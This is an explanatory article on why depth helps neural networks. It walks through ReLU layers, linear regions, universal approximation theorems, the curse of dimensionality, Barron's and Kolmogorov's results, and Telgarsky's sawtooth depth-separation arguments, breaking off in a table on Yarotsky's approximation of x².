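# Why depth matters: how stacks of simple non-linear layers represent complex functions

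## What does stacking layers do to a function?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. It computes the output through a chain of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies the same fixed non-linear function to every sum. Training slightly adjusts the weights, repeatedly, until the outputs on a large set of examples are approximately right. Networks with many layers are called "deep", which gives deep learning, the method behind present-day image recognition and language models, its name.

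That description doesn't explain why many layers should do better than a few. The best-known explanation is in a *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). They argue that each layer turns a representation of the input into a slightly more abstract one, and that with enough of these transformations, "very complex functions can be learned". In an image network, the first layer typically detects edges, the next detects arrangements of edges, and the one after that may combine those into parts of familiar objects. They wrote that with a depth of 5 to 20 layers, a system can pick up the small differences between a Samoyed and a white wolf while ignoring pose, lighting and background.

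That is the claim to examine. Testing it takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Neurons, layers and how to count them

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) credits the idea to McCulloch and Pitts, who offered it as a mathematical model of biological nerve cells. The most common non-linear function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

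ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −3. On the input (4, 1), its sum is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so it outputs 4. On the input (1, 1), its sum is 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, so it outputs 0.

A hidden layer is a row of such neurons that all receive the same inputs. If x is the list of inputs, the weights of the whole row form a matrix W and the biases a list b, and the layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), with ReLU acting on each entry separately. Write T(x) = Wx + b for the part before the ReLU. A network with k hidden layers is then a nest of functions, which one reads from the inside out:

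f(x) = T<sub>k+1</sub>( ReLU( T<sub>k</sub>( … ReLU( T<sub>1</sub>(x) ) … ) ) )

The outermost map only combines the results of the last hidden layer. It has no ReLU after it, so its outputs can be negative.

Two measures of how big a network is come from Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*. Width is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer, and size is the total number of neurons in all hidden layers. A network with three inputs, hidden layers of 4 and 5 neurons and one output has width 5 and size 9. (It has 47 adjustable numbers, since each neuron and the output need one weight per incoming number plus a constant.)

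Depth is more confusing, because authors count it differently. From here on it means the number of hidden layers, so the network just described has depth 2. Arora and colleagues would give it depth 3 because they count the output map as well, as do Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*. Older work sometimes counts the inputs as a layer too. For example, the survey *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) includes an early theorem by Ken-ichi Funahashi about "three-layer" networks that have a single hidden layer, whereas a "three-layer" network in the paper by Arora and colleagues has two. Comparing theorems without converting their depths can make papers that agree seem to contradict each other.

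### Linear layers collapse

Suppose a network had no ReLU at all, only the maps T one after another. Take two inputs, and let layer A send (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 2x₂, x₂). Layer B then sends (y₁, y₂) to (y₁, 3y₁ + y₂). As matrices, written row by row, A is [1 2; 0 1] and B is [1 0; 3 1]. Feeding the output of A into B gives

(x₁ + 2x₂, 3(x₁ + 2x₂) + x₂) = (x₁ + 2x₂, 3x₁ + 7x₂)

and this is what the single matrix [1 2; 3 7], the product BA, does in one step. The constants make no difference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes out the general case: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is again one matrix and one constant. A hundred linear layers collapse the same way, two at a time, so stacking them adds nothing to what one layer can represent.

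With a ReLU between A and B, the layers no longer merge. On the input (1, −1), layer A gives (−1, −1), the ReLU turns that into (0, 0), and B leaves it at (0, 0). On the opposite input (−1, 1), layer A gives (1, 1), the ReLU changes nothing, and B gives (1, 4). A single matrix plus a constant cannot do this, because its outputs at x and −x must add up to twice its output at zero. Here the output at zero is (0, 0), but the two outputs add up to (1, 4). The whole benefit of stacking the layers therefore has to come from the non-linear step between them.

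### The exclusive-or

The smallest well-known function that needs the non-linear step is the exclusive-or of two bits a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a linear function g(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c computed it. Then g(0,0) + g(1,1) and g(0,1) + g(1,0) would both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. But for exclusive-or the first sum is 0 and the second is 2, so no linear function can compute it.

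A linear function g still fails if it only has to be above some threshold on (0,1) and (1,0) and below it on (0,0) and (1,1). The sum g(0,1) + g(1,0) would then be more than twice the threshold and g(0,0) + g(1,1) would be less, but the two sums are equal for any linear g. Geometrically, a linear function with a threshold divides the plane along a straight line, and no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

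One hidden layer with two neurons is enough, because on bits the exclusive-or is just the distance between a and b:

|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle columns show how the hidden layer moves the four corners of the square. It puts (0,0) and (1,1) on the same point, and a linear function can then compute the output. LeCun and colleagues describe hidden layers in general as distorting the input until a linear function can separate the categories.

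The University of Notre Dame lecture notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) build the exclusive-or differently, as OR minus AND, which equals ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(a + b − 2). The last term is always zero on bits, so two neurons are again enough. This network agrees with |a − b| on all four pairs of bits, but at the centre of the square, where a = b = ½, the network outputs 1 while |a − b| is 0.

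### Linear regions

The example with layers A and B also shows what a ReLU network looks like as a whole. Its two hidden neurons compute x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ before the ReLU, and each is either "on" (positive sum) or "off". That leaves four cases:

| Neurons on | Output of the network |
|---|---|
| both | (x₁ + 2x₂, 3x₁ + 7x₂) |
| only x₁ + 2x₂ | (x₁ + 2x₂, 3x₁ + 6x₂) |
| only x₂ | (0, x₂) |
| neither | (0, 0) |

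The lines x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0 cut the plane into four wedges, and the network is a linear map inside each one. This happens in any ReLU network. On a piece of the input space where the same neurons stay on, each ReLU multiplies its input by a constant, either 1 or 0, so the collapse argument applies there. Such a piece is called a linear region.

A ReLU network therefore computes a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces, called a piecewise-linear function. The boundaries between pieces are flat sheets when there are three inputs, and the higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more. Conversely, Arora and colleagues proved that every piecewise-linear function can be computed by some ReLU network. No ReLU network of any size computes x² exactly, because its curve has no flat pieces.

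The shape of a neuron's boundary depends on its layer. Each neuron in the first hidden layer contributes one straight crease. A neuron in a later layer draws a straight crease in a space that earlier layers have already folded, and unfolding that space can turn one crease into several. For example, if the exclusive-or network gets a second hidden layer with one neuron, so that it computes ReLU(|a − b| − ½), that neuron switches on along two parallel lines, a − b = ½ and b − a = ½. Depth has no advantage in this case, because a single hidden layer with the two neurons ReLU(a − b − ½) and ReLU(b − a − ½) gives the same function with fewer neurons in total. But when successive layers each fold the space again, the number of linear pieces can grow far faster than the number of neurons.

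### How to measure a miss

A network represents a function exactly if it equals that function at every input. An approximation allows a gap, commonly measured in one of two ways. Worst-case error is the largest gap over a stated region of inputs. Average error is the mean gap, or often the mean squared gap, over inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution.

The gap between the two exclusive-or networks depends on which inputs occur. If the only inputs are the four pairs of bits, the average gap and the worst gap are both zero. If every point in the square with those pairs as corners is equally likely, the average gap is ⅓ and the worst gap, at the centre, is 1.

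Worst-case and average error can differ by much more. For example, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 might be zero everywhere except for a tent-shaped spike of height 1 and base 0.001. A network that outputs zero everywhere would then have a worst-case error of 1 but an average error of 0.0005. Zhao makes the same point about learning, noting that a network can be close to its target on average and still behave badly in parts of the input space with negligible probability.

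The average gap between a network's output and the target function can never exceed the largest gap. So proving that small shallow networks have a large average gap for some function is a stronger result than proving they have a large worst-case gap, because the first implies the second. When a theorem instead shows that a network can approximate a function, a small gap at every input is the stronger guarantee.

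### Representing, paying and learning

The 2015 claim mixes three questions that have different answers: whether some choice of weights makes a network of a given depth compute the function, how many neurons that takes, and whether training finds those weights. The word "learned" in the quotation implies that training does find them.

The maximum of N numbers separates representation from cost very cleanly. One hidden layer with three neurons gives the larger of two numbers, by an identity that *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) uses as its starting point:

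max(x, y) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y − x)

A knockout tournament then finds the maximum of a longer list. For 1,024 numbers it takes ten rounds, and so ten hidden layers, with 1,023 matches at three neurons each, or 3,069 neurons. Ten layers are not necessary, because in October 2026 Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers can exactly represent any function that a ReLU network computes, including the maximum. But the explicit two-layer network in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) has one layer with a width of order N² and another with a width of at most 2 to a power of order N log N. For 1,024 numbers, N log₂ N is 10,240. This doesn't prove that every two-layer network must be so wide, but it does show that proving two layers can represent a function doesn't establish that anyone could build the network.

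The same caution applies to the classical theorems showing that one hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. As Berzal notes, these theorems do not give the number of neurons required for a given accuracy, nor do they guarantee that training will find the right weights or that a network trained on finite data will do well on new inputs.

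Learning can fail even when a small network can easily represent the function. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the exclusive-or famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their theorems covered only networks without hidden layers, but according to the course chapter *The XOR Problem*, many readers thought they applied to all neural networks. Researchers knew that a network with a hidden layer could represent exclusive-or, but nobody at the time had a broadly effective method for training one.

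Methods for finding suitable weights now exist, but they sometimes fail. *Investigating basin volume with xor networks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment in which a cluster of training runs on exclusive-or got stuck at 75% accuracy, correct on three of the four inputs. The post suggests that unlucky starting weights were the cause. The experiment had few runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

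*Mathematical theory of deep learning* distinguishes a network's error on its training examples from its error on fresh inputs, and the first can be small when the second is large. If the training examples are only the four pairs of bits, |a − b| and the OR-minus-AND network both fit them perfectly. The examples give no reason to prefer either one, yet the two differ by 1 at the centre of the square.

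## If one hidden layer can approximate anything, why add more?

The case for depth rests on what the classical theorems about wide networks with one hidden layer do not prove, so it matters exactly what they state.

### The universal approximation theorem

A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons computes

g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + c₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + c<sub>N</sub>σ(w<sub>N</sub>·x + b<sub>N</sub>)

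Here w₁·x is the weighted sum that the first neuron forms, b₁ is its bias, c₁ is the weight on its output, and σ is the fixed non-linear activation function. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for every continuous function f, every closed and bounded region K and every tolerance ε > 0, we can choose N and the weights so that g is within ε of f at every point of K. This is not true if σ is a polynomial.

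The theorem reached this form in stages. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for continuous sigmoidal activations, which approach 1 for large positive sums and 0 for large negative ones. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended it to any continuous activation that is bounded and not constant. ReLU is unbounded, so it meets neither condition. But the difference ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is sigmoidal, so Cybenko's result also covers ReLU networks. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, then found the exact condition, which is that the activation is not a polynomial.

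Polynomial activations fail however wide the layer is. With σ(t) = t², for example, every neuron computes a quadratic, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic. The biases matter too. Leshno and colleagues give the example of a sine activation without biases, where every network satisfies g(−x) = −g(x) and so cannot closely approximate the cosine on the interval from −1 to 1.

### Building the approximation

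Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. If sums of sigmoids could not approximate some continuous function, one could assign positive and negative weights across the input region, not all zero, so that every sigmoid's weighted total was zero. Taking increasingly steep sigmoids then shows that the total weight on each side of any flat boundary must be zero. Only weights that are zero everywhere have that property, which is a contradiction. This short proof shows that an approximating network exists, but not how to build one.

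For a function f of one input, we can construct the network explicitly. A very steep sigmoid is nearly a step from 0 to 1. The network can approximate f on the interval from 0 to 1 with steps at 1/N, 2/N and so on, each adding the change in f since the last step. If f has slope at most L, the resulting staircase is never more than L/N away from f.

ReLU neurons do better, because they can join the dots with straight lines. The combination

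[ReLU(x − t + h) − 2·ReLU(x − t) + ReLU(x − t − h)] / h

is a tent of height 1 centred at t, which is zero outside the interval from t − h to t + h. A sum of overlapping tents, each scaled to the height of f at its centre, joins the values of f by straight lines. For x² on the interval from 0 to 1, with dots every tenth, the sum simplifies to ten neurons:

0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·[ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + ReLU(x − 0.9)]

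The largest error is 0.0025, halfway between dots. A hundred neurons with dots every hundredth bring it down to 0.000025.

Tents don't carry over directly to two inputs. A neuron in the first hidden layer depends on x only through one weighted sum, so its output is constant along parallel lines that run to infinity. *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (Pinkus, 1999) notes that no finite sum of such functions makes an isolated bump. With a second hidden layer and step activations, a network can make one easily. Four first-layer neurons test whether x₁ and x₂ lie above their lower limits and below their upper limits. A second-layer neuron switches on when the four outputs add up to more than 3.5, so it outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. *Geometric separation and constructive universal approximation with two hidden layers* (Sung, 2026) uses networks that separate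 one region from another to explicitly construct an approximation to any continuous function, with ReLU or sigmoidal activations.

One hidden layer has to take an indirect route, through functions of one weighted sum at a time. For example,

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

Each square on the right depends on a single number, so we can approximate it by joining dots. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x + y runs from 0 to 2 and x − y from −1 to 1. With dots every 0.1, each square needs 20 neurons, and the 40 together give xy to within 0.000625.

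Every polynomial splits up in this way, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. But the number of weighted sums grows quickly with the number of inputs. By the count in Pinkus's proof, a polynomial of degree 10 needs at most 11 of them with two inputs and at most 92,378 with ten.

### What the theorem leaves out

Cybenko's guarantee puts no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights. At the end of his paper, he wrote that he suspected most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The number of neurons also has to depend on the function and the tolerance. With two or more inputs, no fixed number of neurons is enough for every continuous function.

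Large weights cause a different problem. For smooth activations, Leshno and colleagues obtain the powers of x from differences between nearly identical neurons. When h is small, σ(b + hx) − 2σ(b) + σ(b − hx) is close to a multiple of h²x². With the usual sigmoid 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>) and h = 0.001, recovering x² means multiplying that difference by at least ten million. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors can grow to a sizeable fraction of x², making the network unreliable in practice.

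The theorem also guarantees nothing outside the region. The ten-neuron network for x² continues beyond x = 1 as a straight line of slope 1.9, so at x = 10 it outputs 18.1 instead of 100. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the weights from examples either.

### The curse of dimensionality

A counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of neurons needed to approximate functions of d variables on the unit cube with slope at most 1. Cutting each side of the cube into 100 parts makes 100<sup>d</sup> small cubes. We can build a function by putting a small pyramid of height 0.005 in each one, pointing either up or down. Every pattern of ups and downs gives a function with slope at most 1, and any two patterns differ by 0.01 at the centre of some small cube. A network that is within less than 0.005 of one pattern therefore cannot be that close to another, so each pattern needs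 its own setting of the weights.

With ten inputs there are 10²⁰ small cubes, and the weights must encode an independent yes-or-no choice for each. If each weight takes 32 bits of memory, the network needs at least 3 × 10¹⁸ weights. The number of weights needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is known as the curse of dimensionality.

Smoother functions take fewer neurons to approximate because their bumps have to be flatter. If the function has s derivatives, all bounded by a fixed amount, a bump in a small cube of side h can only be about h<sup>s</sup> high. An accuracy of ε then corresponds to cubes of side ε<sup>1/s</sup>, and there are about ε<sup>−d/s</sup> of those. Pinkus gives a matching upper limit. With a smooth activation that is not a polynomial, N neurons in one hidden layer reach an error of order N<sup>−s/d</sup>, so about ε<sup>−d/s</sup> neurons are enough.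 For ReLU he derives the same rate for average error, with s up to (d + 3)/2.

For an error of 0.01, and with the constants left out, the formula gives these numbers of neurons:

| Inputs d | 1 derivative | 2 derivatives | 10 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 3 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 100 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 pixel image) | 10¹⁵⁶⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹⁵⁷ |

The constants depend on d and s, so the entries show only how the cost scales.

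The counting argument holds for any number of layers. A deep network has to encode the same yes-or-no choices as a shallow one, so depth cannot remove the curse of dimensionality for smooth functions in general. If depth helps, it must be for functions with further structure, such as compositions of simpler functions that each take few inputs.

### Barron's theorem

Some functions escape the curse with only one hidden layer. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measured functions by how strongly they oscillate. The Fourier transform writes f as a sum, or more often an integral, of waves. Each wave has a frequency ω, a list of d numbers that gives its direction and how fast it oscillates, and a strength |f̂(ω)|. Barron's constant multiplies each strength by the length of its frequency and adds up:

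C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

For example, cos(5x₁) has C = 5, and cos(5x₁) + 0.1·cos(100x₂) has C = 15. If C is finite, then for every N there is a network with one hidden layer of N sigmoidal neurons whose mean squared error on a ball of radius r is at most

(2rC)² / N

The bound holds for any probability distribution of inputs on the ball, and d does not appear in it.

The proof approximates f by random sampling, much like an opinion poll. Each wave depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, so it can be built from many tiny steps, some up and some down. Across the ball, the steps of all the waves have a total height of at most 2rC, so f is, up to a constant, an average over a huge population of steps. If we average N steps drawn at random from that population, in proportion to their height, the expected squared error shrinks like 1/N, however large the population is. Since random draws meet this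 bound on average, at least one draw meets it, and steep sigmoids can approximate its steps.

Barron's bound depends on the hidden neurons adapting to the function. He also showed that if a method fixes any N building blocks in advance and adjusts only the output weights, its squared error for the worst function with a given C is at least of order N<sup>−2/d</sup>. With ten inputs, cutting that error tenfold takes at least 100,000 times as many blocks, while Barron's bound for neurons falls tenfold with ten times as many neurons.

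A bell curve in d dimensions, exp(−|x|²/2), has C of at most √d. On a ball of radius √d, roughly the distance from the centre at which points from a standard normal distribution lie, the bound becomes 4d²/N. A typical error of 0.01 with ten inputs then needs at most 4 million neurons, and this number grows only with the square of d. The 10²⁰ in the table is for the worst function in a large class, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the bell curve shows that a well-behaved function can be far easier to approximate than the worst case.

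However, C itself can grow exponentially with d. Barron found that it typically does for functions that depend only on the distance from the centre, with the bell curve as an exception. Requiring a moderate C therefore becomes more restrictive as inputs are added, and Pinkus called claims that Barron had "defeated the curse of dimensionality" unfortunate. Still, the class of functions with a moderate C is rich. Barron showed that the constants of their sums, products and polynomials can also be bounded.

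His theorem therefore implies that if one hidden layer needs exponentially many neurons to approximate a function with small average error on a ball of moderate radius, the function must have an exponentially large C. Any proof that a second hidden layer saves that many neurons has to use such a function.

Barron's theorem also does not show how to find a good network efficiently. Building on a lemma by Lee Jones, Barron showed that one can add neurons one at a time, choosing each to nearly minimise the remaining error, and still meet the bound. But finding a good next neuron is a hard search when there are many inputs, and in 1993 Barron knew of no algorithm proven to do this in reasonable time.

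### Exact formulas with two layers

Another classical result seems to make further depth pointless once there are two hidden layers. In the late 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov answered a question from David Hilbert's famous list of 1900, the thirteenth, by showing that addition is the only function of several variables that anyone needs. In the version that Pinkus quotes, every continuous function f of d variables between 0 and 1 equals

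f(x₁, …, x<sub>d</sub>) = Σ<sub>i</sub> g( λ₁φ<sub>i</sub>(x₁) + … + λ<sub>d</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>d</sub>) )

where i runs from 1 to 2d + 1. The numbers λ and the increasing continuous functions φ<sub>i</sub> are the same for every f. Only the one-variable function g changes. This result, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, is an exact equality, not an approximation.

The formula has the same structure as a network with two hidden layers. With ten inputs, the first layer applies 21 functions φ<sub>i</sub> to each input, which makes 210 units, and the second applies g to 21 sums. But these units don't share one simple activation function, as Cybenko noted, and g depends on f.

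With ten inputs, the pyramids gave 2 to the power 10²⁰ patterns, any two of which differ by 0.01 somewhere. Since the φ<sub>i</sub> are fixed, each pattern needs its own g, and the g's for any two patterns must differ by at least 0.01/21, or about 0.0005, at some point. A curve of slope at most 1, recorded to that accuracy, can encode only a few thousand yes-or-no choices, so most of these g's must be extremely steep and jagged. The formula moves all the complexity of a function of ten variables into a function of one. Pinkus wrote that the theorem had seen "few, if any, direct applications".

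In 1999 Vitaly Maiorov and Pinkus showed that each function doesn't need its own activation. They constructed a single σ that is smooth, always increasing and sigmoidal, and proved that two hidden layers of fixed size with this σ can approximate every continuous function on the unit cube to any accuracy. Pinkus gives the sizes as 2d + 1 and 4d + 3 units for d inputs, but in his formula each second-layer unit has its own group of 2d + 1 first-layer units, so with ten inputs the layers have 903 and 43 units.

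The trick is to build the activation function out of polynomials. Polynomials with rational coefficients can come as close as we like to any continuous function of one variable, and we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the simple version in the post *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, the activation between n and n + 1 is a copy of polynomial number n, so a neuron's bias selects the polynomial. Maiorov and Pinkus add a straight line to each copy to make the activation increasing, then use two more units to cancel the line. Three units can therefore approximate any continuous function of one variable, and Kolmogorov's formula builds continuous functions of several variables from functions of one.

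Such a network saves neurons by using weights of enormous precision. For ten inputs, its roughly 11,000 weights must together record 10²⁰ yes-or-no choices to cover all the pyramid patterns, or about nine quadrillion binary digits per weight. Pinkus calls the activation "rather pathological" and advises against using it. The network would also be useless for learning, because at this fixed size it can fit any labelling of any finite set of points. *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* describes it as having an infinite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. A perfect fit to the training examples would therefore be no evidence that the network is right about other inputs.

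The construction does show that two hidden layers can approximate every continuous function with a fixed number of neurons. One hidden layer can't do this when there are at least two inputs, even if the activation function can change with the target function.

Ziming Liu and colleagues revived Kolmogorov's idea in 2024 with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks, which replace each weight with an adjustable curve, usually a spline (a smooth curve pieced together from polynomials). These networks can have any number of layers. Because their curves are smooth, Kolmogorov's exact guarantee does not apply to them.

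The number of neurons needed to approximate a function is a poor measure of its complexity if the activation function can be anything. Leshno and colleagues remark that a single neuron with a suitably built activation can approximate every continuous function of one variable, even though these functions are not all simple. ReLU has one kink and is straight everywhere else, so a ReLU network needs more neurons to create more kinks. The number of neurons it needs depends on how its layers combine them.

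## How does composition get exponentially many pieces from a few neurons?

With one input and one hidden layer, a function with a thousand kinks needs a thousand neurons. A deeper network may need far fewer, because its layers can fold the input repeatedly.

### Folding an interval

The simplest fold takes two neurons:

tent(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0. (Keeping the output at zero beyond x = 1 takes a third neuron.) Inputs x and 1 − x give the same output, so the layer in effect folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length.

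Anything a second layer does to the folded strip appears twice on the original, the second time as a mirror image. If the second layer is another tent, it peaks wherever the first one outputs ½, at x = ¼ and x = ¾, so tent(tent(x)) has two peaks. A third tent makes four. Applying the tent k times gives a sawtooth S<sub>k</sub> with 2<sup>k−1</sup> teeth and 2<sup>k</sup> straight pieces, whose slopes alternate between 2<sup>k</sup> and −2<sup>k</sup>.

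If a and b are the outputs of one layer's two neurons, the combination 2a − 4b doesn't need its own layer, because the next layer can include it in its weighted sums. That layer computes ReLU(2a − 4b) and ReLU(2a − 4b − ½). So S<sub>k</sub> takes k hidden layers of two neurons each. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) gives 2k layers for the same function because it applies an extra ReLU to each tent, which changes nothing for inputs between 0 and 1.

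### How many pieces a network can have

To show that shallow networks cannot keep up, we need an upper limit on their pieces. For one input, L hidden layers of width w give at most

(w + 1)<sup>L</sup>

pieces. The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose the layers so far have cut the input line into P intervals, and that all their outputs are straight lines on each interval. A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of those outputs, which is also a straight line on each interval, so it crosses zero at most once there. The w neurons of the layer therefore add at most w breaks per interval and cut it into at most w + 1 parts. The number of intervals goes from P to at most P(w + 1), and it starts at 1.

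Telgarsky derives a slightly looser limit on the number of pieces, (2w)<sup>L</sup>, from two facts. If two functions have p and q pieces, their sum has at most p + q, while feeding one into the other can give as many as pq. Widening a layer adds functions, and adding another layer composes them.

Ten folds make 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons for that, and one with two hidden layers of equal width needs a width of at least 31. These limits are nearly exact, since a single layer of p neurons can zigzag p times across the interval:

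| Hidden layers | Fewest neurons the limit allows | Neurons in a network that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 62 | 64 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

At this size, the second layer provides most of the saving and further layers add little, but they matter for longer sawtooths. A sawtooth made with forty folds takes 80 neurons in forty layers, compared with at least 2.1 million in two layers and 1.1 trillion in one. With one input, going from one hidden layer to two reduces the number of neurons to roughly its square root at best. An exponential saving from a single extra layer requires many inputs, which is a separate line of work.

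### Telgarsky's theorems

So far the argument only rules out exact representation. Telgarsky proved that a shallow network can't come close to the sawtooth either.

His 2015 version is about sorting points into two classes. Take n = 2<sup>k</sup> evenly spaced points 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, and label them alternately 0 and 1. The sawtooth S<sub>k</sub> equals the label at every point. Take any function with t pieces and read its output as a 1 when it is at least ½ and as a 0 otherwise. The function crosses ½ at most 2t − 1 times, so this 0-or-1 output is constant on each of at most 2t stretches of the line. Stretches with one or two points contain at most 4t points in total. All other points lie in stretches of three or more, where the labels alternate but the output doesn't, so at least a third of them are misclassified. The function therefore misclassifies at least (n − 4t)/3 points.

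A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 101 pieces, so with 1,024 points it misclassifies at least 207. In general, a network with at most one piece for every eight points misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a similar result for average error instead of error on a set of points. For every positive whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons whose output differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from that of any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2<sup>k</sup> neurons. These layer counts include the output. The deep network computes a sawtooth of the first input alone, using k³ + 4 folds. It applies an extra ReLU to the result of each fold, and without these, k³ + 4 hidden layers of two neurons are enough.

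The cubes are larger than ReLU networks need. With them, the deep network has fewer neurons than the shallow ones it outperforms only when k is at least 12. Telgarsky wanted one theorem to cover many kinds of unit, including activations built from polynomial pieces, units that take a maximum, and sums of decision trees. Polynomial pieces can oscillate more than straight ones, so the target needs more folds to oscillate more than the shallow networks can. NYU Tandon's lecture notes *The role of depth* (2022) cover only ReLU and use L² + 2 folds against networks of depth L.

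Why does the average error stay above a constant? Draw a horizontal line at height ½ through S<sub>k</sub>. It cuts off 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 small triangles, alternately above and below the line, plus half a triangle at each end. Each has height ½ and base 1/2<sup>k</sup>, so its area is 1/(4·2<sup>k</sup>). A continuous function with t pieces crosses the line at most t times. Between crossings it stays on one side, while the triangles keep alternating, so it is on the wrong side of about every other one. Each time, it adds at least the triangle's area to the error. Allowing for the triangles that contain a crossing, the average error is at least

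1/8 − (t + 1)/(4·2<sup>k</sup>)

For ten folds and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the average error is at least 0.10. A network that ignores its input and always outputs ½ has an average error of 0.25, so the 100 neurons cannot do much better than a constant. More folds make more triangles, but each is proportionally smaller, so the error doesn't shrink.

### Is the sawtooth a fair test?

The obvious objection is that nobody wants to compute S<sub>k</sub>, because its slope is 2<sup>k</sup>. With ten folds, changing the input by 1/1,024 can take the output from 0 to 1, and with forty folds, a change of less than a trillionth can do so.

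NYU Tandon's notes describe the iterated tent as a bit extractor, since each fold uses up one binary digit of the input. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic stores a number between ½ and 1 with 24 binary digits, so after 24 folds the computed output is exactly 0 or 1, and from the 25th fold on it is 0 for every such input. A computer using this format therefore can't compute the 40-fold network correctly.

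A single layer of N neurons can approximate any function of one input on the interval to within L/(2N), where L is the function's greatest slope, by connecting points on its graph with straight lines. If exponentially many neurons still leave a constant error, then L must be exponentially large. Telgarsky's theorem therefore doesn't apply to gently sloping functions of one input at moderate accuracy, which a single layer can approximate without exponentially many neurons.

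The construction is also fragile. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and biases, and most of its structure disappeared. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of pieces, but this is consistent with the later result because "small enough" can be very small.

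The damage depends on the kind of error. A consistent error leaves the growth exponential, but with a smaller base. Suppose every fold comes out 10% too low, so that the tent peaks at 0.9 and has slopes of 1.8 and −1.8. After ten folds, the slope is ±1.8<sup>10</sup>, or about ±357, on every piece. Because the output stays between 0 and 0.9, it has to change direction often enough to leave at least 397 pieces, which is well below 1,024 but still far more than 20 neurons could produce in one layer.

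### Squares and products

The sawtooth is more useful as a building block than as a target. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, used it to compute x² on the interval from 0 to 1 by the formula

x² ≈ x − S₁(x)/4 − S₂(x)/16 − … − S<sub>m</sub>(x)/4<sup>m</sup>

The approximation starts with the straight line y = x from (0, 0) to (1, 1). It lies above the curve x² by at most ¼, at the midpoint. Subtracting a tent of height ¼ gives two straight lines that meet the curve at 0, ½ and 1. Each lies above the curve by at most 1/16, at its midpoint, so the next correction is two tents of height 1/16. Because the second derivative of x² is constant, all the tents needed at one stage have the same height, and S<sub>2</sub>/16 supplies both at once. Each stage doubles the number of tents but needs only one more layer. An arbitrary curve would need tents of different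 heights, which the sawtooth could not supply.

After m terms the largest error is 2<sup>−2m−2</sup>, so each layer cuts it by a factor of four. For x = 0.3, where the correct answer is 0.09:

| Terms subtracted | Latest sawtooth value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
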